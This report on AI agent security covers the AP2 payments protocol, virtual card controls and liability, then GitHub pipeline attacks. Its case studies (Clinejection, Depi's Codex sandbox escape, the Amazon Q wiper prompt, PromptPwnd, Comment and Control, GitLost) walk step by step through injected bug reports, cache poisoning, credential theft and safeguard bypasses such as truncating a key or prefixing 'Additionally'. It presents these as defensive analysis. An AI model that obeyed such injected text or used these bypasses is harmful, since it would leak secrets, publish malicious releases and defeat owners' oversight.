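These samples are very small. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as 69 percent, and two out of ten with anything from about 3 to 56 percent. Those ranges apply only to this model and these hand-written attacks. The researchers measured the ranking, not completed sales, and the customer still had to approve the cart.

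The data leak seems to have come more from how the researchers built their shop than from how AP2 works. Their agent let a language model decide whose details to release. The current AP2 specification, which is newer than the version they tested, requires ordinary code for such checks.

The ranking attack is a more serious problem for AP2, because the attacker's text influences the agent before anyone signs, so no signature could have prevented it. If planted text leads Tolland's agent to offer the manager the 34-dollar cartridges and she approves them, both mandates are genuine and every check passes. Her signature proves that she authorised 40 boxes at 34 dollars from that seller, but not that the agent compared the offers fairly, and she may never learn about the 30-dollar boxes.

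### What the protocol designers reply

AP2's designers agree with much of this. AP2 "assumes that preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a possible attacker. Its listed threats include an injection that leads an agent to choose a bad or malicious product. The designers argue that the signed limits bound the damage even when the agent chooses badly.

Signed limits work well against payments that an attacker orders outright. If the manager has signed for up to 1,300 dollars at three named suppliers, an attacker's request for 5,000 dollars through PayPal fails on both the amount and the payee. The limits help much less with steering. The order of 34-dollar cartridges costs 1,360 dollars, and a manager who leaves some room for price changes might well have signed for 1,400. The designers also point out that the merchant's signature protects its offer from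 tampering, but this doesn't help when the merchant wrote the injection.

The larger payment companies have built on the same approach in 2026. In April, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would develop AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard built with Google. According to an article on the FIDO Alliance's site, Verifiable Intent combines the buyer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record.

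Such a record could help an auditor detect steering after the purchase. If it shows that the manager asked for the cheapest cartridges, the auditor can compare the purchase with other offers from that day. But someone has to make the comparison, and the other offers may no longer be online.

Several other projects deal mainly with identity and authority:

- EMVCo, the body that manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents. It would give the companies in a payment access to what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).
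- Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are writing common standards for recognising trusted agents, as described in The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026).
- The two card networks have also joined about two dozen firms in an alliance to standardise authorisation and risk management, as reported by Adams (2026), in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*.

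Recognising an agent helps a merchant turn away impostors, but it is no protection against prompt injection, because a merchant will still recognise Tolland's agent after the agent has read a hostile page.

### Card controls that limit the loss

Tolland does not have to wait for new standards. Many issuers and expense-management companies already offer *virtual cards*, which are card numbers with their own restrictions. The issuer applies the restrictions when the payment request arrives and never reads the catalogue page, so the attacker's text cannot override them.

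| Control | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use number | Further charges, including by someone who steals the number after it has been used | One bad payment |
| Per-purchase limit | A single large payment | Many small payments |
| Merchant lock | Payments to unknown merchants | Overpriced or oversized orders from a permitted merchant |
| Expiry date | Later charges, such as subscription renewals | Anything charged before that date |

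Each control is weak by itself. With a limit of 500 dollars per purchase and no other restriction, 40 payments would use up Tolland's 20,000 dollars. A card locked to a large online marketplace may work with any seller on it. An expired card stops payments for a subscription but does not cancel it, so the seller may still send a bill.

The controls work much better in combination. For the cartridges, Tolland could issue a single-use card number with a limit of 1,300 dollars, locked to one approved supplier and valid until Friday. An attacker who took complete control of the agent could waste at most about 1,300 dollars with that card, and only at that supplier. The limit would also block the 34-dollar cartridges, but only because the manager knew roughly what they should cost.

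The protection that card restrictions give depends on who sets them. If the agent picks a supplier from pages it has read and then requests a card locked to that supplier, an injection in those pages can get the card locked to a supplier the attacker chose. If the agent can issue cards or raise their limits, an injection can make it do so before it makes a purchase. A person, or a program that reads no outside text, should set the allowed suppliers and spending limits.

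### Getting the money back

The chance of recovering a bad payment depends heavily on how the agent paid.

A card payment is the easiest to reverse. Tolland can ask its issuer for a *chargeback*, in which the issuer takes the money back from the merchant's bank under the card network's rules. The deadline is usually about 120 days, but it varies with the network and the reason for the claim. A claim is strong if the goods never arrived. If a fake shop has already emptied its account, the shop's bank normally has to cover the chargeback.

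Chargebacks are little help when someone has steered an agent toward a particular product. Tolland's agent placed the order, and the cartridges arrived as described. The card network's rules have no obvious dispute category for a buyer whose software was misled about the alternatives. Tolland could return the cartridges if the seller allows it.

Once Tolland's bank sends a bank transfer, it cannot take the money back on its own. It can ask the receiving bank to return the money, which may work if the money is still in the account and the account holder or the law permits it. Instant transfers arrive within seconds, so a thief can move the money on before anyone at Tolland sees the payment. Criminals already use bank transfers for this reason in email invoice fraud.

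Cryptocurrency payments are the hardest to recover, because no bank or network operator can reverse a completed payment on a system such as Ethereum. The owner's best hope is that the thief sends the money to an exchange that agrees to freeze it, or that the currency has an issuer that can freeze it. The licence scam Zscaler described accepted both cards and cryptocurrency, so a victim's chances of recovering the money would have depended on which one the agent picked. A company that doesn't need to pay in cryptocurrency can remove the option from its agent.

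### Who bears the loss

The law on stolen cards doesn't fit purchases made by an agent under prompt injection well. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit also covers business cards, but an issuer can agree different terms with a company that gives its cards to ten or more employees. Many other protections for disputed credit card charges cover only consumers, so a business depends largely on its card agreement and the card network's rules.

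Whether a payment by a deceived agent is unauthorised is a harder question. The Act counts a use as unauthorised when the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. Someone has *apparent authority* when the company's own conduct would lead a reasonable outsider to believe that they are allowed to act for it.

An issuer could argue that Tolland gave its agent a card and told it to buy things, so the agent had authority even when it bought the wrong thing. Companies generally bear the loss when an employee with a company card makes a foolish purchase. Tolland could reply that the real user of the card was the stranger who wrote the hidden text, and that this person had no authority. Tolland's argument seems stronger when the hidden text caused a payment to a thief than when it steered a purchase, because in the second case Tolland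 received goods it had wanted. The Act was written long before such agents existed, and its wording does not settle the question.

It also matters whether the seller planted the text. Under the electronic transactions laws of most US states, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. A supplier that shipped 400 boxes in good faith therefore has a good claim to its money. A seller that planted the text has a much weaker claim because Tolland could accuse it of fraud or misrepresentation. Tolland would have to prove what was on the page when the agent read it, which is a reason to keep copies of the pages an agent reads before it pays.

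Businesses usually have less protection when they pay by bank transfer. Under the rules that most US states apply to business transfers, the customer generally bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A payment that Tolland's agent made with Tolland's credentials would pass such a procedure. In the UK, banks have had to refund many victims of transfer scams since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim, but the only businesses the scheme covers are very small ones. It is also unclear whether deceiving a customer's software counts as deceiving the customer.

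AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* leaves open whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the issuer is liable for a wrong payment. It offers mandates as evidence to help the card networks decide, but the specification does not cover the details of how disputes would work.

That evidence could easily count against the buyer. If the agent paid within limits that the manager had signed, the merchant can produce her signature and show that its checks all passed. A payment outside the limits would suggest that one of the companies handling it had failed to check. So under AP2, a company that signs broad limits may have a weaker claim than one that signs narrow limits, and may have to bear the loss.

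## Releasing software and changing live systems

The card's limit caps how much Tolland's purchasing agent can lose in a month, but nothing comparable limits the damage its release agent can do. A bad version of the pump-control software would run in every laboratory that installed it.

### How a release reaches users

GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, runs pipelines through a service called GitHub Actions. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the service in detail. A project's maintainers write *workflows*, files that list tasks and the events that start them. A workflow can start when someone opens a bug report or proposes a change to the code, at a set time, or when another workflow finishes. GitHub then runs the workflow's *jobs* on temporary machines. A typical job fetches the project's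 code, installs the software it depends on, and runs the tests.

The maintainers also decide what each job can access. A job gets a temporary token for the project's repository (its stored code and history), which lets it read the code and, in some cases, change it. Some jobs also get *secrets*, the stored credentials for outside services. At Tolland, the publishing job needs the credential for uploading a new version, while the job that sorts bug reports only needs permission to label and answer them. To save time, jobs can share a *cache*, where one job leaves downloaded components for the next.

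Tolland publishes its software as a *package*, a named, versioned bundle of code, in a public *registry* such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. Anyone with Tolland's publishing credential can upload a new version, and npm will deliver it to everyone who requests the latest one. The package can include a script that runs during installation, before the customer opens the program. Many computers install updates automatically, and other developers may have built the package into their own products, so a bad version can also reach people who have never heard of Tolland.

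AI agents often install packages that no person chose. The security company Bloom found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines (reported in Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Those figures exclude each package's dependencies.

### Cline's bug-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort and answer incoming bug reports. Two settings made this dangerous, according to Cline's *Post-mortem*: one let anyone with a GitHub account start the agent by opening a report, and the other let the agent run commands on the machine running the workflow. The workflow also copied each report's title straight into the agent's prompt.

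The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem within days. In *Clinejection* (2026), he set out how an attacker could get from a bug report to Cline's publishing credentials:

1. The attacker opens a report whose title looks like an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package.
2. The agent installs it, and the package's installation script runs the attacker's code. The model never sees what the script contains.
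3. The attacker's code fills the shared cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then saves altered components under the same names.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test release loads the altered components and runs the code hidden in them.
5. That job holds the publishing credentials, so the code can send them to the attacker.

The sorting job could read the code and answer reports, but it could not change the code and had no publishing credentials. A maintainer who checked only those permissions could reasonably have thought it safe. It was unsafe because any job on the project's main branch could write to the cache, including jobs that had no use for it.

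Cline's test-release credentials could also publish production releases. The two stores that carry its editor extension tie each credential to a publisher, not to one product. npm ties each credential to a package, and Cline used the same package for test and production releases. Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the risk. But that approval was a step in Cline's own pipeline, so someone with a copy of the credential could skip it by uploading a release from any computer.

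### Khan's test and the real attack

Khan ran his test on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic account. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, installed the package in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. He reports reproducing only this first stage. For the rest of the chain, he relied on Cline's published workflow files and a cache-tampering tool he had written and used in earlier research.

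| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw to Cline privately. Three more attempts to reach the company over the next five weeks also fail. |
| January 28 | An unknown account opens a bug report on Cline's real repository with an injection in the title. |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way. |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the sorting agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials. |
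| February 10 | Someone emails Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials. |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all of them. |
| February 17 | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. |

Michael Bargury later discovered the January 28 report by searching a public archive of GitHub activity. He found that the report's title copied one of Khan's tests (Bargury, 2026, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*). Khan's copy of the repository had been public, so anyone following his accounts could have seen the tests weeks before he published. Five minutes after opening the report, the unknown account closed it and changed the title to "user error". Khan denies that the account was his, and Bargury is confident that it belonged to someone else.

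This report probably led to the theft of the npm credential. The nightly failures in the following days match the traces that Khan's tool leaves, and the anonymous email suggests that someone had credentials before Cline finished replacing them. But the attacker deleted the script that the planted package downloaded, and Bargury could not recover it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used the injection.

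Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after Khan's disclosure, which is when the unauthorised release came out. The theft probably happened earlier, because the sorting agent was gone within half an hour of the disclosure.

The release was possible because Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on February 9. Its staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0. It was identical to the previous version except for a new installation script, which added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, to the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

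The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The package normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours, so the attacker could rely on ordinary traffic and did not have to persuade anyone to install the bad version. Some of those downloads would have come from automated systems rather than people.

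SafeDep and Bargury both think the release was a demonstration, since OpenClaw did no damage. The same script could have installed software that steals passwords. The attacker may also have had the credentials for Cline's editor extension until February 9, and that extension probably accounted for most of Cline's five million installs. Cline checked every release in the period and found no others that were unauthorised.

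### Depi's attack on the Codex repository

In November 2026, Worty and Madder of the security company Depi described a similar route into OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent whose npm package has millions of downloads a month. The route in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* also started with an agent that labelled bug reports. Any GitHub user could trigger this agent, and the workflow put the report's title and text into its prompt. In May, Wang and colleagues had used the same workflow as their main example of the problem.

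The shared cache was again the route from the labelling job to a more privileged one. But OpenAI had two protections that Cline lacked. Its agent ran in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network connections a process can reach. OpenAI also stored no permanent npm credential that an attacker could copy and use later. Depi's researchers found a way out of the sandbox and took temporary tokens from the memory of the program that ran the job. They then worked out how an attacker could use altered components and a fake release to take control of a publishing job.

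Worty and Madder write that they gained control of the publishing pipeline. Antipov (2026) is more cautious in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. According to Antipov, Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment, but did not show that it could publish a malicious version of Codex. The escape also used a looser sandbox setting than the one in OpenAI's public configuration, and GitHub had restricted writing to the cache in June. It is therefore unproven that the whole attack would have worked on the real repository.

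OpenAI evidently thought the first step was serious enough to fix, since it replaced the agent with a plain call to a model that has no tools for running commands.

### Amazon Q and the instruction to delete everything

A poisoned release can contain instructions for an agent as well as code. Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that runs inside the editor VS Code, had more than 964,000 installs by July 2025. Toulas (2025) reported in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* that someone added a prompt to its source code that month. The prompt told the agent to wipe the user's computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the prompt to users in version 1.84.0.

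The intruder got in without prompt injection. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to a token in the build system that had too many permissions. The intruder used it to add the prompt to the public code, and the pipeline automatically included the change in the next release. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports the intruder's claim that a proposed change on July 13 brought "admin credentials on a silver platter". The release followed four days later.

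AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. The intruder described the intrusion as a warning about Amazon's security, according to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, so the error may have been deliberate. Amazon did not publicly acknowledge the problem until July 23, by which time a working version would have had almost a week to run.

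The damage would have depended on what each developer's agent could reach. Wiping a laptop that held only copies of code would mean a day or two of reinstalling. But an engineer at Tolland might be logged in to the cloud account that runs the company's live customer database, and the agent's commands would use that login. A bank can reverse some payments, but a deleted database can only be restored from a backup, and the agent could delete that too if it were in the same account. Marking outsiders' text as untrusted would not have helped, because the instruction arrived inside Amazon's own update.

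An attacker could also have reached the same agent through a single file. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how hidden instructions in a file led the extension to run commands on the developer's machine. AWS fixed this in August 2025. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) says the developer had to have a chat open and deliberately access the malicious file, but acknowledges that some commands could run without confirmation. This kind of attack reaches one developer at a time, whereas the poisoned release went to everyone who updated.

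### Is this just ordinary pipeline insecurity?

Much of the Cline attack would be familiar to an engineer who had never used a language model, and Khan says that none of its parts is new. GitHub (2026), in its plans for Actions, cited three recent attacks on other projects as evidence that attackers now target pipelines themselves. According to Bargury, the account that attacked Cline had tried to attack a different project the day before, without involving a language model, by hiding a command in the name of a code branch.

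The best evidence for the objection is an attack on TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript packages, in May 2026. An outsider proposed a harmless-looking code change, and a badly configured workflow ran code from it with the project's privileges. According to InfoQ (2026), that code altered the shared cache, waited for a publishing job to load it, and then released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The attack reached companies including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software.

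| | Cline | OpenAI's Codex | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider submits | Bug report | Bug report | Proposed code change |
| What acts on it | Agent that can run commands | Agent that can run commands, inside a sandbox | Ordinary job without an agent |
| Route to publishing | Shared cache (presumed) | Shared cache | Shared cache |
| Publishing credential | Long-lived | Short-lived | Short-lived |
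| Outcome | One unauthorised release | Partial demonstration in a test environment | 84 malicious versions |

So an attacker doesn't need an agent, and the most damaging of the three attacks didn't involve one. The objection is right from the cache onwards, but it is much weaker for the first step. A stranger's bug report was only text for a maintainer to read until Cline added its agent. Cline said the new arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

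Bug reports could also be dangerous in older pipelines if a maintainer carelessly inserted a report's title into a command, but that mistake can be reliably fixed, as SQL injection can. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker has to supply valid code to exploit an ordinary script, but only has to influence an agent in plain language. In June 2026, GitHub released a version of its standard code-fetching step that by default blocks the most common forms of an older mistake, the one behind the TanStack attack (GitHub, 2026). GitHub could block it because it has a recognisable form in the workflow file, whereas a persuasive bug report has no such form.

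Agents have also made this kind of vulnerability more common. Wang and colleagues examined 13,392 workflows that use language models and confirmed that 496, or nearly 4 percent, were exploitable. They reported 187 of the new cases to maintainers and heard back about 26. Only 21 of the 1,033 ready-made components they examined for adding AI to a workflow had an explicit setting for who may start the model.

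Agents bring at least one weakness that older pipelines did not have. Coding agents look in the repository for a file containing the maintainers' guidance on how to work on the project, and an outsider can include such a file in a proposed change. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found in *GitInject* that the agent reviewing the change may load the outsider's file as if the maintainers had written it. They tested this and other attacks on real GitHub workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and at least one serious attack succeeded against each provider's agent. Some attacks made the reviewer miss a malicious change, which matters greatly if a company treats the agent's review as its approval. The researchers had changed one setting in Google's workflow to give it access to secrets, so the Google result may not apply to the standard version.

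Their results also show that an attack's success depends heavily on the pipeline around the agent. Of the 69 attack methods they tried on real infrastructure, 55 failed, many because a sandbox or network rule blocked them. AgentDojo, a simulated benchmark used to test many defences, rated 10 of the 14 successful methods as safe. It has no real machine for running pipeline jobs, so it could not show what a command would reach there if the agent obeyed it.

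### Fewer tools for the agent

An agent that sorts bug reports needs to read them and choose labels. Cline's could also run commands, edit files and browse the web. Khan recommended letting it only read files and use a few GitHub commands, but Cline went further and removed the agent. With OpenAI's replacement, an attacker can probably still get a report mislabelled, but the model cannot run anything.

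Tolland's case is a little harder because its release agent has to run commands to reproduce bugs. The company could split the work between two agents. One would sort bug reports and have no command line. The other would reproduce bugs on a disposable machine with no secrets, no access to the cache and no connection to the publishing job. An attacker who deceived the second agent would control a machine that Tolland already planned to delete.

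Tolland could also restrict who can start the agent, since GitHub now lets a project list the people allowed to start its workflows. But bug reports come from customers, and an agent that ignores customers would not save much work. A maintainer could approve each run instead, though Isbarov and colleagues point out that this protects the project only when the maintainer says no. Once the maintainer approves, the agent reads the same hostile text with the same permissions.

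### No shared storage with publishing jobs

A job that publishes software can download its components afresh each time, which adds a few minutes to each release. Cline made this change after the attack. It closes the route from the sorting job to the publishing job, however the attacker gained control of the sorting job.

GitHub has since closed much of it for everyone. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that an outsider can start can no longer write to the cache of a project's main branch, but can still read it. Cline's sorting agent ran in such a job, so the same attack would now fail at that step. Projects can also set cache access separately for each job. These rules don't cover other things that jobs share, such as files passed from one to the next, so Tolland would still have to check what its publishing job loads and where it came from.

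Test releases also need their own credentials. Khan advised Cline to publish them under a different name and from a different account, so that an attacker who compromised the nightly job could reach only people who had signed up for test versions.

### Short-lived publishing credentials

The token in the Cline case still worked on February 17, eight days after the company thought it had revoked it. After the attack, Cline switched to *trusted publishing*, which leaves no stored token to revoke. When the publishing job starts, GitHub issues a signed statement of which repository and workflow the job belongs to. npm checks this against what the maintainers registered and, if they match, gives the job a credential that soon expires. Each new version now also comes with a signed record of the source code and the job that produced it, which makes an upload from somewhere else easier to spot.

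Short-lived credentials do not protect against an attacker who is already inside the publishing job. TanStack used trusted publishing, and nobody stole its npm tokens, but the attacker's code ran in the publishing job and published from there.

The identity check can be wrong too. Bloom discovered that npm had been recognising repositories by name, which can pass to a new owner, instead of by permanent ID number. According to Adebayo, this left more than 1,500 packages open to takeover until GitHub fixed it on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. Trusted publishing is still clearly better than a permanent token, since it prevents the easiest kind of theft and the most likely clean-up mistake.

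### A person's approval before release

Since May 2026, npm has let maintainers add an approval step before a package from their pipeline is published. The pipeline uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). A maintainer then has to approve it with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) notes that the pipeline can still run at night without anyone present, because only the release has to wait for approval.

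The registry enforces this approval, whereas the project's own pipeline enforced the one Cline already had. Maintainers can configure trusted publishing so that npm rejects the workflow's attempts to publish directly. Tolland would also have to revoke any older tokens that still allow direct publishing, or a thief could use them to bypass the queue.

The approval step should work well against releases that nobody expected. A Cline maintainer who found version 2.3.0 in the queue and did not remember making it would probably have asked questions, and someone at TanStack would surely have noticed 84 new versions in six minutes. Approval is much less reliable when an attacker slips code into a release that the maintainer is waiting for. The version number and notes are correct, so the maintainer is likely to approve the release, especially if releases go out every night.

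GitHub can also withhold the credential for changing a live system on Tolland's own servers until a named person approves the job. This would stop a deceived agent from deploying a new version or deleting a database without that approval. But the person has to see what the job will do, and can't rely on a summary written by the agent, because the attacker may have influenced it.

For packages, a better check is to build the release again on a clean machine and compare the two results. Cline did something similar after the attack, comparing the npm packages from the original exposure period with its source code, file by file. A company that compares the two builds before approving a release could catch code that entered through the cache, as long as the second build doesn't load the same cache.

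## Leaking secrets and private code from a pipeline

An agent that cannot publish or change code can still do serious harm if it can read private data and write somewhere an attacker can see, such as in a comment on a public project's bug report.

Suppose Tolland restricts its release agent to reading files and answering bug reports. A stranger files a report that tells the agent to quote a certain file in its reply. If the file contains a password, the agent posts it on Tolland's public page. This is *exfiltration*, moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it. The attacker doesn't need a server to receive the data, and a firewall that blocks unknown addresses doesn't stop this, because the agent is supposed to send comments to GitHub.

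### PromptPwnd

A pipeline usually gives secrets to a job as *environment variables*, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. An agent running in the job can often read them.

Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes how the security company Aikido used this method in December 2025 against the agent that sorted bug reports for Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. The workflow put each report's title and text into the agent's prompt. The agent could run only four commands, which printed text or let it view, comment on and edit bug reports. But its job held a key for the Gemini model, an access token for Google's cloud, and a repository token with permission to edit bug reports and proposed code changes.

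Aikido's test report described a broken login button, followed by text disguised as extra guidance from the project. The agent obeyed the text and edited the report to include the model key and the repository token. The cloud token could have leaked the same way.

Google's workflow passed the report's text through environment variables, which stops the machine from running that text as a command. This defended against an older attack but not against prompt injection, because the model still read the text.

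Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the problem within four days. Aikido also found that at least five Fortune 500 companies were "impacted", which seems to mean their workflows had the same weakness. It reports no theft from any of them.

The ready-made workflow components for Codex and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are safer by default because they start only for people who can already change the repository. Maintainers can turn this restriction off so that the agent answers everyone. If they do so for Claude Code, an attacker can almost always extract a privileged repository token, according to Daelman. For Codex, the attack also requires a second unsafe setting.

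### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published a similar attack that he had developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University against three companies' agents. Its name, "Comment and Control", is a pun on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hacked machines. The attacker uses GitHub in place of such a server, both to send instructions to the agents and to receive the stolen credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the details.

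| Agent | Where the injection went | What the attacker got | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a proposed code change | Credentials, shown as a "security finding" or in the job's log | $100 | Blocked one command |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and comments of a bug report | A full API key | $1,337 | Added warnings to the agent's standing instructions |
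| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Invisible comment in a bug report | Secrets, despite a filter on environment variables and a network firewall | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

The first two attacks started automatically. The third required someone at the target to assign the bug report to Copilot. That person would have seen a report that looked harmless, because GitHub does not display the kind of comment that held the injection.

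Guan mainly objects that the fixes left the agents with the same tools. Anthropic blocked *ps*, a command that lists running programs, but did not limit the agent to the few tools a code review needs. Guan expects a reworded attack would still work, although he did not try a full attack after the fix. Google added warnings, but these are more text that competes with the attacker's for influence over the model's output.

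Anthropic had known about the problem since October 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic raised the problem's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the bounty in November. It added a note to its documentation but issued no public advisory, so a company already using the agent could easily have missed the warning.

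### The Claude Code action

Two more reports on Claude Code's GitHub component followed in June 2026. Both involved a Linux file that lists a running program's environment variables.

In January, RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt, found a hole in the rule that only trusted people may start the agent. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that the check let through every GitHub App, a type of automated account, on the assumption that an administrator had installed it. But anyone can create an app, and any app can open a bug report on a public repository. RyotaK's report looked like an error message, with commands that seemed to offer a way to recover. Claude read the special file and copied its contents into the bug report.

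Anthropic fixed the check in four days. RyotaK then pointed out that Anthropic's own example workflow let anyone start the agent, and that many projects had copied it. Over the next three months, Anthropic closed several routes by which secrets could leak. It stopped publishing a summary of each run by default. It restricted the command for viewing a bug report because the command also accepted web addresses, and an agent could have sent a secret to an attacker's site as part of an address. It also removed secrets from the environment of any command the agent started.

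That last measure did not cover the agent's file-reading tool. Microsoft (2026) found that it ran inside the main program, where the environment still held Anthropic's API key. In a lab test, Microsoft used an injection that presented the task as a compliance review and told the agent to leave off the key's first seven characters. The shortened key no longer looked like a key, so the model did not refuse to print it and GitHub's automatic scanner did not redact it. All of Anthropic's keys begin the same way, so an attacker could put the missing characters back. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic blocked the tool from reading files that expose the environment on May 5.

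The researchers had reached the secrets of similar jobs through different tools, and each fix mostly blocked the tool they had used. RyotaK has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system. In the Codex attack, Worty and Madder reached another program's memory through a debugging channel in the machine's temporary folder, so they did not need the agent's own environment. The general problem, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), is that the programs in a job share one machine and can all see the secrets stored in its environment variables and configuration files. A list of forbidden commands therefore fails if an attacker finds any route to those secrets that it does not block.

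The problem persisted in August, when the security company Novee presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat conference. According to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026), a single bug report from an outsider could compromise an automated workflow, with stolen credentials among the possible results.

### GitLost

Private code can leak even if the agent never sees a credential. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, let a team describe an automated job in plain English and have an agent carry it out. *GitLost*, by Levi, describes an attack that the security company Noma published on July 6.

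Noma's workflow started when a person or another automation assigned a bug report. The agent read the report and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. In the report, the attacker posed as a vice-president of sales who had just met a customer, and included a question about what a private repository's README, the file that introduces a project, contained. The agent fetched the file and posted it as a public comment.

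GitHub's safeguards blocked the request until Noma added the word "Additionally" to the start. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports Noma's explanation that the word made the request look like part of a task already under way. Nobody can be sure why a model changes its answer, but a safeguard is weak if adding one word can bypass it.

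The demonstration used Noma's own repositories. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), it leaked one private README and one public one. A README is rarely very sensitive, but the agent could also read the rest of the private repository. At Tolland, that could include the code for an unreleased pump, or a password that a developer deleted from the current version but not from the repository's history.

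Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, whereas Expert Insights describes it as mainly an over-permissioned workflow. Expert Insights' description seems more accurate. GitHub's documentation says that these workflows can read other repositories with a personal access token that covers them, so someone has to grant that access. That person may not have realised that a stranger could exploit it through a bug report. Noma proposed adding a warning about this to the documentation, but GitHub had not done so when the findings came out, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. The article also says that the flaw has no code fix. That is true of the model's tendency to follow injected instructions, but a company can revoke the broader token in a few minutes.

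### Demonstrations and real attacks

The leaks described so far were all demonstrations, mostly by companies that sell security products or testing, and none of the reports names a company that lost secrets or code to a criminal in this way. However, RyotaK notes that someone exploited a variant of the misconfiguration in the wild, citing the Cline case. The injection in that case probably led to the theft of a publishing credential.

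Microsoft began its research after seeing attackers attempt prompt injection in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. One attacker worked on a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an agent handled new bug reports. The attacker planted a report that asked for "diagnostic telemetry" and listed the steps for adding an invisible image to a page. The agent prepared the change, which, if published, would have run code in visitors' browsers and stolen the tokens that kept them logged in. Microsoft thinks the attacker was testing what worked before using it or reporting it.

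A larger campaign hid commands, rather than prompt injections, in bug reports. The commands targeted workflows that unsafely insert outsiders' text into a script. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises findings from the security company Radware, which counted at least 83 malicious posts on 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on September 1. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases but could not tell whether any code had changed. So somebody already has the software to send hostile bug reports to dozens of projects in under an hour, and could switch to prompt injections mostly by changing the text.

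Thefts could also have gone unnoticed. Unlike a key leaked in a comment, which is easy to see, a key sent to an attacker's site as part of a web address leaves only a line in a log that few people read.

### What a stolen secret is worth

A secret's value to a thief depends on what it permits, its *scope*, and on how long it works, its *lifetime*.

| Secret | What a thief can do with it | Typical lifetime |
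|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Run the model at the owner's expense and, with some providers, read files stored in the account | Until someone revokes it |
| A job's own repository token | Whatever the workflow allows in that one repository, such as editing bug reports | Until the job ends |
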